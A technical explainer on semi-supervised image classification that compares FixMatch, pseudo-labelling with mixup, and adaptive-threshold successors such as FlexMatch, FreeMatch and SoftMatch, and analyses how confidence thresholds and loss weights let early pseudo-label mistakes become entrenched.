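Strong alteration also makes the loss much larger. If the network trained on the weakly altered copies, the three accepted photographs would have losses of 0.030, 0.041 and 0.010, and ℓᵤ would be only 0.020. A high threshold selects photographs on which the network is already almost certain, so training on their weakly altered copies would change it little. The strongly altered copies are still hard to classify, and most of the learning comes from them.

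Sohn and colleagues tested this design on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels. When they trained on weakly altered copies instead of strongly altered ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% the network would score by giving every image the same label. The 250 labels did little to prevent this, since a flexible network can fit them all and still classify nearly all other images badly. Training diverged early when they made the pseudo-labels from strongly altered images, and the network overfitted its own pseudo-labels when they made them from unaltered images.

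### The original results

Sohn and colleagues reran the earlier methods, using the same network and training procedure for all of them. These are their CIFAR-10 error rates, in per cent. The labels-only networks and FixMatch used RandAugment.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 64.01 | 39.12 | 12.74 |
| Pi-model | – | 54.26 | 14.01 |
| Mean Teacher | – | 32.32 | 9.19 |
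| MixMatch | 47.54 | 11.05 | 6.42 |
| UDA | 29.05 | 8.82 | 4.88 |
| FixMatch | 13.81 | 5.07 | 4.26 |

The Pi-model did worse than the labels-only network in both settings tested, because strongly augmenting the labelled images reduced error more than the Pi-model's consistency term did with weak augmentation. Some of the progress from the Pi-model to FixMatch therefore comes from better augmentation, which helps even without unlabelled images. But augmentation can't explain most of the gap between the Pi-model and FixMatch at 250 labels, because the labels-only network also used RandAugment there and still had nearly eight times FixMatch's error.

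UDA's 8.82% with 250 labels is well above the 5.43% that Xie and colleagues reported on the same type of network. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch that also uses expected class proportions, came close to FixMatch with 250 labels and beat it on CIFAR-100.

FixMatch was less reliable with very few labels. A different form of strong augmentation lowered the 40-label error to 11.39%, but five runs on the same 40 labels, differing only in their random seeds, had errors from 5.46% to 13.32%. With one randomly chosen label per class, accuracy ranged from 49% to 85%. The choice of labeled examples explained much of this variation. Ten very typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while ten outliers gave 10%, no better than guessing.

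### How these methods compare now

FixMatch has largely lost its advantage over labels-only training on pre-trained models, as the averages from Zhang and colleagues show. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent across six datasets, each with two different numbers of labels. The results are for fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. SoftMatch, a successor to FixMatch, gives less confident pseudo-labels a lower weight instead of discarding them.

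| Method | Starting from CLIP | Starting from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7 | 56.0 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 47.6 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 50.2 |
| Self-training on pooled pseudo-labels | 60.5 | 61.2 |

The effect varied widely around these averages from task to task. Starting from CLIP, FixMatch raised accuracy from 66.8% to 72.8% on photographs of 397 kinds of scene, with six labels per class. Starting from DINOv2, it lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8% on a four-class task of judging distance in driving scenes, with five labels per class. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings without labelled validation data, as someone with few labels would have to. Across the methods they tested, the chosen settings scored an average of 2.6 points below the best available ones, so poor tuning probably doesn't account for the whole 8-point deficit with DINOv2.

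Another of their experiments suggests that the unlabelled loss itself can lower accuracy. They fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labelled data alone and then continued training it with SoftMatch. Accuracy fell on all three datasets, including from 68.4% to 63.5% on images of textures. They had picked these datasets because SoftMatch already did badly on them, so the result doesn't show how common such drops are.

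Their own method has no confidence threshold. Each of the fine-tuned models votes for one class, and the shares of the vote become a soft pseudo-label. If three of four models vote "cat" and one votes "dog", the target is 75% cat and 25% dog. Counting votes keeps an overconfident model from dominating the target, as it could if the probabilities were averaged. A fresh copy of a pre-trained model then learns from these targets in a single round. Agreement between different models partly replaces the agreement between altered copies of an input that FixMatch relies on. Models with different training are less likely to share a mistake than one network is to repeat its mistake on two altered copies.

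Recent methods still use FixMatch as a component. *SemAlign* (2026) builds on it to train classifiers for kinds of images absent from their training data, because FixMatch had outperformed other semi-supervised methods on that problem. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses it to label a dataset before deciding which examples to keep. Like FixMatch, *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a loss that adds a weighted cross-entropy against pseudo-labels to a labelled term. But its first pseudo-labels come from a pre-trained model's text descriptions of the classes, and it constrains their overall class proportions, which rules out giving every image the same label.

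## How early mistakes become confident mistakes, and what mixup changes

Suppose 100 unlabelled photographs of dogs lie close together, with no labelled photograph near them, and the classifier computes the same logit for all of them. Early in training it gives "dog" a probability of 0.45, which makes the logit −0.20. Entropy minimization pushes a logit away from zero, so each step lowers the probability of "dog" for all 100 photographs. The table shows how their predictions change when every step moves the logit by exactly the entropy gradient.

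| Step | Probability of "dog" | Entropy | Loss against the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.688 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.651 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.476 | 1.70 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.261 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.156 | 3.31 |

The training loss falls at every step because it includes the entropy but not the loss against the true label. No other term counteracts the drift, because the labelled loss doesn't involve this logit and the consistency loss stays at zero as long as altered copies of the photographs have the same logit. If the classifier had started at 0.55, the same twenty steps would have taken it to 0.96.

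Hard pseudo-labels without a threshold would reach 0.18 in four steps rather than ten. FixMatch's threshold of 0.95 would leave these photographs out at first, because the classifier is only 55% confident in the wrong class. They would enter training if something else raised that confidence to 95%.

The mistake also becomes harder to undo. At the start, a change of 0.20 in the logit would correct all 100 photographs. After twenty steps, it would take a change of 3.28, about sixteen times as much. In a real network, training on other, labelled images can produce such changes, because all images share the network's weights. Experiments would have to show whether the changes come early enough and in the right direction.

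### Certainty on wrong predictions

Arazo and colleagues trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, starting with ten passes through the labelled images alone. The network's predictions for the unlabelled images became the first soft pseudo-labels. The network then trained on all the images, and after each pass the researchers replaced every pseudo-label with its latest prediction. Because soft pseudo-labels give weak guidance, the researchers added the average entropy of the network's predictions to the loss, with a weight of 0.4. Another term discouraged the network from putting every image in the same class.

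To track confirmation bias, they measured how certain the network was when it was wrong:

r = −(1/M) Σ (1/C) Σ log p꜀

The first sum runs over the M images that the network currently gets wrong, and the second over the C classes. With ten classes, a wrong prediction that spreads its probability evenly has a value of 2.30, while one that puts 0.91 on a single class and 0.01 on each of the others has a value of 4.15. There is no upper limit. Computing r requires the true labels, so researchers can use it only on datasets where they have hidden the labels themselves.

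When the network trained on its pseudo-labels without precautions, its certainty on wrong predictions rose sharply. Networks trained on correct labels also tend to become overconfident, so the pseudo-labels may not have caused the rise. The error rates are more informative. Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies, mixup and a minimum of 16 labelled images in every batch of 100, and measured the error on 5,000 held-out images.

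| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive pseudo-labels | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, each remedy reduced error by between 17 and 20 points, and together they reduced it by almost 39. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the reduction came from mixup.

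Training on the labelled images alone gave test errors of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Naive pseudo-labels therefore seem to have made the network worse with 500 labels and much better with 4,000. The comparison is rough, because the labels-only network had the benefit of dropout and extra colour changes. But if it holds, the pseudo-labels themselves raised the error in the 500-label case, and a shortage of labels alone would not explain the result.

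The certainty measure r and the error rate did not move together, since a network can be less sure of its mistakes and still make many of them. With 500 labels, adding the labelled images to mixup lowered r only slightly but cut the error from 32.10% to 13.68%.

### What mixup does to confidence

For two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂, mixup trains the network on:

x = δx₁ + (1 − δ)x₂, y = δy₁ + (1 − δ)y₂

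Arazo and colleagues drew δ uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If a dog photograph with the pseudo-label "cat" is mixed 70/30 with a photograph labelled "dog", the target is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". The wrong pseudo-label still affects training, but the loss no longer rewards the network for predicting "cat" with certainty on the mixed image.

A small calculation shows why mixup also limits confidence on the original images. Suppose the logit changes in a straight line between two images with different labels, from a at the first to −a at the second. Ordinary training on hard labels always favours a larger a, which pushes both predictions towards certainty. With mixup, a large a makes the network too confident on the mixtures, so the average loss is lowest at a = 2.6, where each original image's label gets a probability of 0.93.

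Real networks are more complex than this. A flexible one could match the target of every mixture and still be certain about the original images, and mixing images with the same label continues to reward certainty. But mixup encourages a network to change its predictions gradually between training images. In a system that reuses its predictions as soft pseudo-labels, a less confident prediction becomes a less confident target on the next pass, which slows the feedback loop.

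Mixup softens correct predictions as much as wrong ones because it does not identify which pseudo-labels are wrong. The softening gives training on the labelled images, and on the images the network already classifies correctly, more time to change the shared weights before the network becomes confident in a mistake.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a linear classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. The classifier's confidence depends on the size of its weights, and mixup shrinks them. The paper measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 predictions right at a confidence of 0.9, the gap for those predictions is 0.2. The paper proves that mixup reduces this error when the classifier has about as many parameters as training examples, but increases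 it when parameters are few. In experiments with neural networks, mixup similarly improved calibration in large networks and could harm it in small ones.

They also analysed a single round of pseudo-labelling, which improved calibration under certain conditions when labels were scarce and could worsen it when labels were plentiful. Adding mixup to the final training step improved calibration in both cases. These results are compatible with the apparently opposite findings of Arazo and colleagues. A classifier trained on very few labels is often badly calibrated to begin with, so pseudo-labels have room to help, and a single round gives mistakes no chance to build up.

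Related evidence comes from research on wrongly labelled data, where the bad labels originate outside the network. *DST* (2021) describes a method that trains two networks together on such data. Removing mixup from this method lowered final accuracy at every level of label noise.

### Labelled images in every batch

With 500 labels, a random batch of 100 images contains about one labelled image. To see how this affects the balance of the loss, suppose that the same proportion of the dog photographs are labelled and that the classifier again starts at 0.45. Soft pseudo-labels equal to the current predictions contribute no gradient at first, so only the labels and the entropy term initially change the classifier.

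| Labelled images per batch of 100 | Push towards "dog" from labels | Push away from "dog" from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0055 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.088 | 0.020 |

The photographs drift towards the wrong class with one labelled image but move towards the right one with sixteen. Raising the weight of the labelled loss would also push them towards the right class, but Arazo and colleagues preferred to repeat the labelled images because the network then takes more frequent steps towards the true labels, rather than occasional large ones.

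The two remedies also work better together. When mixup pairs images within a batch at random, an unlabelled image has about a 1% chance of being paired with a labelled one in the first case and a 16% chance in the second, so more of the mixed targets in the second case contain some correct information.

Repeating the labelled images too often increases the error. With 500 labels, the error was 13.14% with at least eight labelled images per batch, 14.58% with 32 and 19.40% with 64. At 64 per batch, each labelled image appears about 160 times for every pass through the unlabelled ones, compared with 17 times at 16 per batch. The network probably starts to memorize the labelled images.

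Extra labelled images don't directly help a cluster that contains no labels, such as the original 100 dogs. They can help only through the shared weights, and how well that works depends on the network.

### Where the remedies failed

Arazo and colleagues also ran the combined method on two other networks. With 4,000 labels, it worked on all three, with errors between 5.94% and 6.90%. With 500 labels, the error was 13.90% on an 18-layer residual network but 29.50% on a Wide ResNet, which many semi-supervised experiments use. They reported that the Wide ResNet fitted wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the labelled images.

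The number of weights doesn't explain the failure in any simple way. The Wide ResNet had 1.5 million, the 13-layer network 3 million and the 18-layer network 11 million, yet the last two did about equally well.

Dropout that switched off 10% of the units cut the Wide ResNet's error to 14.14%, and adding random colour changes cut it further to 10.94%. Switching off 30% of the units brought the error back to 30.56%. Neither addition helped the 18-layer network. A method that depends this much on the dropout rate is hard to use with few labels, because choosing the rate also requires labelled images. Arazo and colleagues had 5,000 labelled images for choosing it, ten times as many as they used to train the network.

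With dropout and colour changes, the final version had a test error of 8.80% on the 13-layer network with 500 labels, compared with 27.45% for Mean Teacher. With 250 labels, its error was 9.37% on the same network, but 23.86% on the 18-layer network and 24.81% on the Wide ResNet, where MixMatch's error was 11.08%. So pseudo-labels without a consistency term could compete with the consistency methods of 2019, though not reliably when labels were very scarce.

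### Few labels or reinforced mistakes

Poor accuracy with few labels doesn't necessarily mean that a method has reinforced its own mistakes, because a classifier that learns from only one or two labeled images per class starts out worse and may simply stay worse.

FixMatch's wide spread of accuracy with one label per class is ambiguous in this way. When Sohn and colleagues trained four networks on the same ten labelled images, accuracy varied much less, from 61% to 67% with one set of ten and from 68% to 75% with another. The experiment doesn't show whether poor images led to a bad start that never improved or to mistakes that training then made worse.

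In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) measured confirmation bias by the accuracy of pseudo-labels at the end of training. They trained FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch with a separate confidence threshold for each class, on the "two moons" data. Final accuracy was almost the same with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much lower with 2. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch's accuracy dropped similarly, from 94.86% with 40 labels in total to 59.06% with 10.

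A sudden drop in accuracy could come from a feedback loop, in which a slightly worse start leads to a much worse end. A simpler explanation is that when there are very few labels, a cluster may have no labeled examples. We can't distinguish these explanations from final accuracy alone, because it reflects both the mistakes present at the start and those added during training.

The same problem appears in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) reports that as the amount of labelled data shrank, threshold-based methods accepted pseudo-labels more readily and false ones increased sharply. The threshold therefore failed when labelled data was scarce, which is when users most need it. This result doesn't show how many of the false pseudo-labels came from training on earlier false ones.

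Self-training in rounds could offer a cleaner test, because each new student learns from a fixed teacher. *Design Choices for Enhancing Noisy Student Self-Training* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2024) states that confirmation bias makes performance level off after a few rounds, but it reports only the best score over three rounds, not the score for each round. Its most striking result is on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, where even the best student did worse than the first teacher. The teacher, trained on labels alone, had an accuracy of 63.9%, while the best student reached 62.24% with soft pseudo-labels and 59.24% with hard ones.

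Training on their teacher's mistakes may not be the only reason the students did worse. Each student started from random weights and trained on every labelled image 100 times, while the teacher had trained on each one 400 times. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the students from earlier weights instead, accuracy rose to 65.86%, above the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the students outperformed their teachers even when they started from random weights.

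Guaranteeing a share of labelled images in each batch added at most 0.16 points on any of the three datasets, which had between 1,000 and 10,000 labels. This is consistent with the small effect that Arazo and colleagues found with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10.

### Changing the pseudo-labels

Better evidence for reinforcement comes from experiments that keep the labelled images fixed and change how the network uses its pseudo-labels.

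Wen and colleagues varied when they combined FlexMatch's own pseudo-labels with extra ones, using the two-moons data with two labels per class. They made the extra pseudo-labels by grouping the points into clusters and spreading each label through its cluster. They used them for only five passes, starting at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Over 20 runs, the extra pseudo-labels helped more the earlier they were introduced. This is what we would expect if mistakes reinforce themselves, since an early correction prevents later training on the same mistakes. But part of the difference may arise because FlexMatch's own pseudo-labels were worst at the start, so the same addition corrected more of them.

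One experiment on CIFAR-10 with ten labels compared adding extra pseudo-labels with choosing better images to label. The extra pseudo-labels came from clustering the features of a network trained without labels.

| Labelled images | Without extra pseudo-labels | With extra pseudo-labels early on |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 58.17% | 68.01% |
| Chosen near cluster centres | 76.65% | 82.95% |

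Choosing better images raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points, and using better early pseudo-labels raised it by 6 to 10. The averages cover only three runs, and runs with random images varied by 13 to 16 points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. Keeping the extra pseudo-labels until the end of training lowered accuracy, because the network's own pseudo-labels were better by then.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, separated the two sources of error explicitly. They measured the share of wrong pseudo-labels in each class before and after self-training:

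data bias = error before self-training

training bias = error after self-training − error before

Data bias depends on which images have labels and on the network's starting weights. Training bias is the bias that self-training adds or removes. Chen and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, using a network pre-trained on other images. FixMatch raised the accuracy of some classes from 60% to 80%, which is a training bias of −20 points. In other classes, accuracy fell from 15% to 0%, which is a training bias of +15 points on top of a data bias of 85 points.

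These classes had the same four labels throughout, so the shortage of labels alone can't explain why their accuracy fell. Overall accuracy doesn't show this drop, because FixMatch raised it from 48.2% to 53.1% even though the 20 worst classes ended with an average of 1.0%.

They also found that the accuracy of FixMatch's accepted pseudo-labels kept falling during training, eventually to below 60%. This is weaker evidence, because a network that becomes more confident also accepts harder images, which would lower the accuracy even if it learned nothing wrong.

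Their main test of reinforcement was to cut one path by which a mistake returns to the part of the network that made it. A classifier has a large body that turns an image into features and a small final part, the head, that turns features into class probabilities. Chen and colleagues gave the network two heads:

1. The first head learns only from labelled images and supplies the pseudo-labels.
2. The second head learns only from those pseudo-labels, and the researchers discard it after training.
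3. Both heads train the shared body.

A wrong pseudo-label can still distort the shared features, but it can no longer move the first head's boundaries directly. The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy for a network pre-trained with labels and one pre-trained without.

| Method | Pre-trained with labels | Pre-trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, one head | 53.1% | 51.4% |
| Two heads that teach each other | 53.4% | 52.5% |
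| Separate heads, linear second head | 58.2% | 59.0% |
| Separate heads, nonlinear second head | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Separate heads with a worst-case head | 70.4% | 68.2% |

This experiment isolates reinforcement better than the others here. The labelled images are the same in every row, and adding a second head barely helps if both heads still learn from pseudo-labels. Keeping pseudo-labels away from the head that produces them adds 5 to 10 points.

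The worst-case head adds a further gain that is almost as large, or larger. It is trained to classify the labelled images correctly while its other predictions differ as much as possible from the current pseudo-labels. The body then learns features that make even this head's predictions match the pseudo-labels. Chen and colleagues intended this to reduce data bias, and the gain suggests that much of FixMatch's remaining error was there before reinforcement began. But the procedure changes how the whole body learns from pseudo-labels, so the gain isn't a clean measure of data bias.

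Amini and colleagues reran FlexMatch with and without Debiased Self-Training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Debiased Self-Training helped on both datasets, more so on CIFAR-100, but it helped less as the number of labels increased. They attribute this to the network making fewer pseudo-label mistakes when it has more labels to learn from.

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a learned correction of pseudo-labels to methods such as FixMatch and FlexMatch. In its experiments, correction alone did not improve a learner that already adapted its confidence threshold, and sometimes made it worse. The largest gains came when the researchers also selected which pseudo-labels to correct.

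### Mixup in newer methods

Thresholds and strong augmentation have not eliminated overconfidence. *CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-100, predictions that FixMatch and FlexMatch made with more than 90% confidence were correct less than 65% of the time. Late in training, more than 13% of the unlabelled images still had wrong pseudo-labels.

Adding mixup to these methods is not a dependable cure. Rahman and colleagues tried random mixup, which can pair any two images, and a targeted version that always pairs a labelled image with an unlabelled one. The targeted version also matches images the network finds easy with ones it finds hard, judging difficulty by how far the logit of the assigned class has stayed above the others during training. These are the error rates with FixMatch:

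| Dataset and labels per class | FixMatch | With random mixup | With targeted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 7.29% | 8.98% | 7.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 4.91% | 6.89% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 44.45% | 50.53% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 25 | 29.88% | 27.17% | 28.34% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 22.88% | 20.76% | 22.30% |
| STL-10, 4 | 36.34% | 40.69% | 37.30% |
| SVHN, 4 | 3.65% | 2.48% | 3.63% |

With four labels per class, random mixup increased the error on three of the four datasets. Rahman and colleagues argue that random pairs often combine two wrong pseudo-labels, which spreads the errors to new training examples. SVHN was the exception, perhaps because FixMatch already gets over 96% of its digits right and has few wrong pseudo-labels to spread. On CIFAR-100 with more labels, random mixup reduced the error by more than the targeted version did.

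This is consistent with the large gains Arazo and colleagues found. Their naive method had no confidence threshold and no strong augmentation, so mixup was the main restraint on overconfidence. FixMatch already has both, so mixup has less overconfidence to correct. Arazo and colleagues also found that mixup needed a steady supply of labelled images when labels were scarce, and the targeted version provides this by including a labelled image in every pair.

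Targeted mixup mainly improved calibration. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labels per class, it lowered FixMatch's expected calibration error from 21.19% to 12.68%, while classification error fell by only 1.54 points.

The timing of mixup mattered too. Rahman and colleagues applied it to SoftMatch on CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, this time allowing pairs of unlabelled images. With a warm-up phase of about 100 passes at the start of training, the error was 41.5%, somewhat worse than SoftMatch's 37.11% without mixup. Without the warm-up, it was 86.95%. On STL-10 the difference was much smaller, 19.70% against 23.41%. The CIFAR-100 network trained without a warm-up was wrong about most images but less overconfident, with a calibration error of 16.5% against 30.63% for the network with one.

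## How the loss weight and the confidence threshold are set

The unlabelled-loss weight λ and the confidence threshold τ largely determine how fast a network's early mistakes feed back into its training. The weight λ sets how strongly the unlabelled images count relative to the labelled ones, and the threshold τ sets which predictions become pseudo-labels.

### Starting with a low weight

A network's predictions are poor early in training, so most early methods gave the unlabelled loss little weight at first and raised the weight later. Lee argued that too much weight disturbs learning from the labelled digits, while too little loses the benefit of the unlabelled ones.

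| Method | Highest weight | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's pseudo-labels | 3 | Zero for 100 passes through the data, then a straight rise until pass 600 |
| Mean Teacher, as rerun by Oliver and colleagues | 8 | S-shaped rise over the first 200,000 of 500,000 steps |
| MixMatch on CIFAR-10 | 75 | Straight rise over the first 16,000 steps |
| FixMatch on CIFAR-10 | 1 | Constant |
| FixMatch on ImageNet | 10 | Constant |

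Mean Teacher multiplies its maximum loss weight by exp(−5(1 − x)²), where x goes from 0 to 1 during the ramp-up period. The weight starts below 1% of the maximum and reaches 29% halfway through the period.

The weights of 8 and 75 are less extreme than they look, because these two methods use a squared-difference loss, which has a much smaller gradient than cross-entropy when the model is confidently wrong. For example, if there are two classes and the model predicts 0.01 where the target is 0.99, the gradient with respect to the logit has magnitude 0.98 for cross-entropy and 0.02 for the squared difference.

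Sohn and colleagues found that FixMatch did not need to ramp up the weight on the unlabelled loss. They suggested that the confidence threshold has a similar effect, since few predictions reach 0.95 early in training. FixMatch counts rejected images as zeros when it averages the unlabelled loss, so if it accepts 5% of images, a weight of 1 acts roughly like a weight of 0.05. By the end of training on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, it accepted 98%. But this effect depends on the network being unsure early in training. If the network becomes overconfident after fitting a handful of labels, the unlabelled loss gets its full weight while the pseudo-labels are still poor.

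### When one label cannot correct a mistake

A short calculation shows how a large weight can make a mistake permanent. Take a cluster of images that all share one logit z in a two-class problem, and suppose one of them has a label. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

L = −ln p + λH(p)

The entropy gradient derived earlier, −z·p(1−p), gives

dL/dz = −(1−p) − λz·p(1−p) = −(1−p)(1 + λzp)

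Gradient descent raises z, correcting the mistake, as long as 1 + λzp is positive. This always holds when the network already gives the true class the higher probability, because z is then positive. If the network gives the wrong class the higher probability, z is negative, and the correction stops where λ|z|p reaches 1.

The product |z|p is zero at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches zero. In between, it reaches a maximum of 0.278 where |z|(1−p) = 1, at z = −1.278 and p = 0.218. A wrong state can therefore persist only if λ exceeds 1/0.278, or about 3.6.

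| λ | Mistake persists if p starts below | p then settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | – |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

With λ = 5, the network ends up 92% confident in the wrong class for every image in the cluster, including the labelled one. It doesn't reach full certainty because the gradient from the entropy term fades as confidence nears 100%, while the gradient from the label does not.

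The λ in this formula is the weight of entropy relative to the labelled loss within one cluster, which can differ from the weight in the training code. Suppose a method averages the labelled and unlabelled losses separately, and a cluster holds a tenth of the unlabelled images but only one of 40 labels. The entropy weight within this cluster is then four times the overall weight, so an overall weight of 0.9 is enough to reach the critical value. After many tuning trials, Oliver and colleagues chose an entropy weight of only 0.06.

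Hard pseudo-labels are riskier without a threshold. If p is the predicted probability of the correct class and λ is the loss weight, a wrong pseudo-label pushes that class's logit down by λp, while the true label pushes it up by 1−p. These balance at p = 1/(1+λ), which is below 0.5 for any λ above 1, so the mistake persists. With a threshold of 0.95, the wrong pseudo-label applies only while p is at most 0.05, and its push can then match the true label's only if λ is at least 19. FixMatch's real margin is smaller because it trains on strongly altered copies, where the network is less certain and a wrong pseudo-label pushes harder.

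### A grid of loss weights

Arazo and colleagues measured how much the weights matter by varying the weight on the entropy term and the weight on the term that discourages the network from putting every image in the same class. They trained their pseudo-label method on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, using mixup and at least 16 labelled images per batch of 100. The table gives the error on held-out images, in per cent.

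| Class-balance weight | Entropy weight 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.94 | 29.64 | 60.76 | 83.96 |
| 0.4 | 20.92 | 12.88 | 17.62 | 38.40 |
| 0.8 | 23.50 | 13.68 | 14.72 | 25.92 |
| 2 | 31.30 | 14.80 | 14.62 | 23.40 |

The highest error, 83.96%, came from combining the largest entropy weight with the smallest class-balance weight, and it is close to the 90% error of random guessing. A very small entropy weight also gave poor results in every row, probably because the soft pseudo-labels then stayed too vague for the network to learn much from them.

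The calculation for a single cluster roughly fits this pattern. With 16 labelled images in a batch of 100, entropy weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 2 correspond to λ values of 2.5, 5 and 12.5 in the formula. The soft pseudo-labels no longer affect the balance once they have caught up with the predictions. But the formula leaves out the class-balance term, and strengthening that term at an entropy weight of 0.8 cut the error from 60.76% to 14.62%.

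The choice of weights mattered much less with more labels. With 4,000 labels, 15 of the 16 combinations had errors between 6.88% and 8.82%, and the exception, at 33.98%, was the same bad corner of the grid. Arazo and colleagues took their usual weights, 0.8 for class balance and 0.4 for entropy, from earlier work on wrongly labelled data without tuning them, and the resulting error was within one percentage point of the best in the grid.

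### The number of pseudo-labels against their accuracy

A higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate pseudo-labels. In a hypothetical example, a two-class network makes 1,000 predictions and is well calibrated, meaning that 90% of its predictions at a confidence of 0.90 are right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Confidence with doubled logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 297 | 0.9999 |
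| 0.90 | 200 | 180 | 0.988 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 0.941 |
| 0.70 | 150 | 105 | 0.845 |
| 0.60 | 150 | 90 | 0.692 |

A threshold of 0.95 accepts 300 pseudo-labels, of which 3 are wrong. Lowering it to 0.85 accepts 500, of which 23 are wrong. With no threshold, all 1,000 are accepted and 168 are wrong. The rejected images are the ones the network has most to learn from, a drawback that *When Confidence Fails* stresses.

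Now suppose the network doubles its logits, which changes no predicted class but makes it overconfident, as the last column shows. The threshold of 0.95 accepts 500 predictions, and the number of errors among them rises from 3 to 23. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would correct this, because the predictions are still ranked correctly by confidence. An older rule that Amini and colleagues describe would also correct it. That rule accepts a set share of the predictions, taking the most confident first, and increases the share each round until it reaches half.

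Overconfidence can also make the ranking of predictions by confidence unreliable. If only 255 of the 300 most confident predictions were right, 15% of those pseudo-labels would be wrong, and no threshold could separate them from the others. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that deep networks are strongly prone to overconfidence, and proposes measuring agreement over many altered copies of an image instead. If all 30 of 30 copies get the same class, the true rate of agreement is probably at least 90%, which is good evidence that the prediction is stable, though it could still be wrong.

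Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch with eight thresholds on one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The last two columns describe the unlabelled images at the end of training.

| Threshold | Test error | Wrong among accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 6.39% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 5.87% | 5.40% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 5.35% | 99.8% |
| 0.85 | 5.12% | 4.32% | 99.3% |
| 0.90 | 4.90% | 3.85% | 99.2% |
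| 0.95 | 4.84% | 3.47% | 98.1% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 2.30% | 96.4% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 2.06% | 92.1% |

They concluded that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than the quantity. The table supports this for low thresholds, which raise the error by up to 1.6 points. At thresholds of 0.75 and above, the errors differ by at most 0.28 points. This is less than the variation between different sets of 250 labels, so the test can't show that 0.95 is better than 0.75 or 0.99. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they used a threshold of 0.7.

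### Thresholds that adapt

A fixed threshold treats every class and every stage of training alike. If the network learns cats quickly and dogs slowly, few dogs reach 0.95, and the network keeps training mostly on cats. *FlexMatch* (2021) therefore lowers the threshold for classes that lag behind. In its basic form, the threshold for class c is

τ(c) = τ × n(c) / max n

where n(c) counts the unlabelled images that the network assigns to class c with a confidence of at least τ, and max n is the largest such count. If 4,000 images pass as cats, the most of any class, and 2,000 as dogs, the threshold stays at 0.95 for cats and falls to 0.475 for dogs. The count stands in for the accuracy of each class, which nobody can measure without labels. If the network confidently mistakes dogs for cats, cats look well learned.

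FreeMatch, from 2023, also adjusts the overall level. After every batch it updates two running averages, both of which start at 1/C for C classes:

τ ← ατ + (1−α) × average confidence in the batch

p̃(c) ← αp̃(c) + (1−α) × average probability of class c in the batch

The threshold for each class is then

τ(c) = τ × p̃(c) / max p̃

With ten classes, FreeMatch's overall threshold starts at 0.1 and rises as the network becomes more confident. FreeMatch therefore uses most predictions early in training, whereas FixMatch uses few at first and more as confidence grows, without needing a schedule for the loss weight.

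SoftMatch gives a prediction with confidence m the following weight:

weight = exp(−(m−μ)² / 2σ²) if m < μ, and 1 otherwise

where μ and σ² are running estimates of the mean and variance of the network's confidence. With μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, a prediction at 0.7 gets a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.6 gets 0.14.

Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, list error rates for all four methods, in per cent:

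| Dataset and labels per class | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch | SoftMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 8.27 | 5.14 | 4.90 | 5.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 5.02 | 4.96 | 4.91 | 4.91 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 | 53.43 | 50.09 | 49.18 | 49.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 25 | 34.23 | 33.39 | 32.85 | 33.10 |
| STL-10, 4 | 40.74 | 22.19 | 26.52 | 22.40 |
| SVHN, 4 | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.75 | 2.92 |
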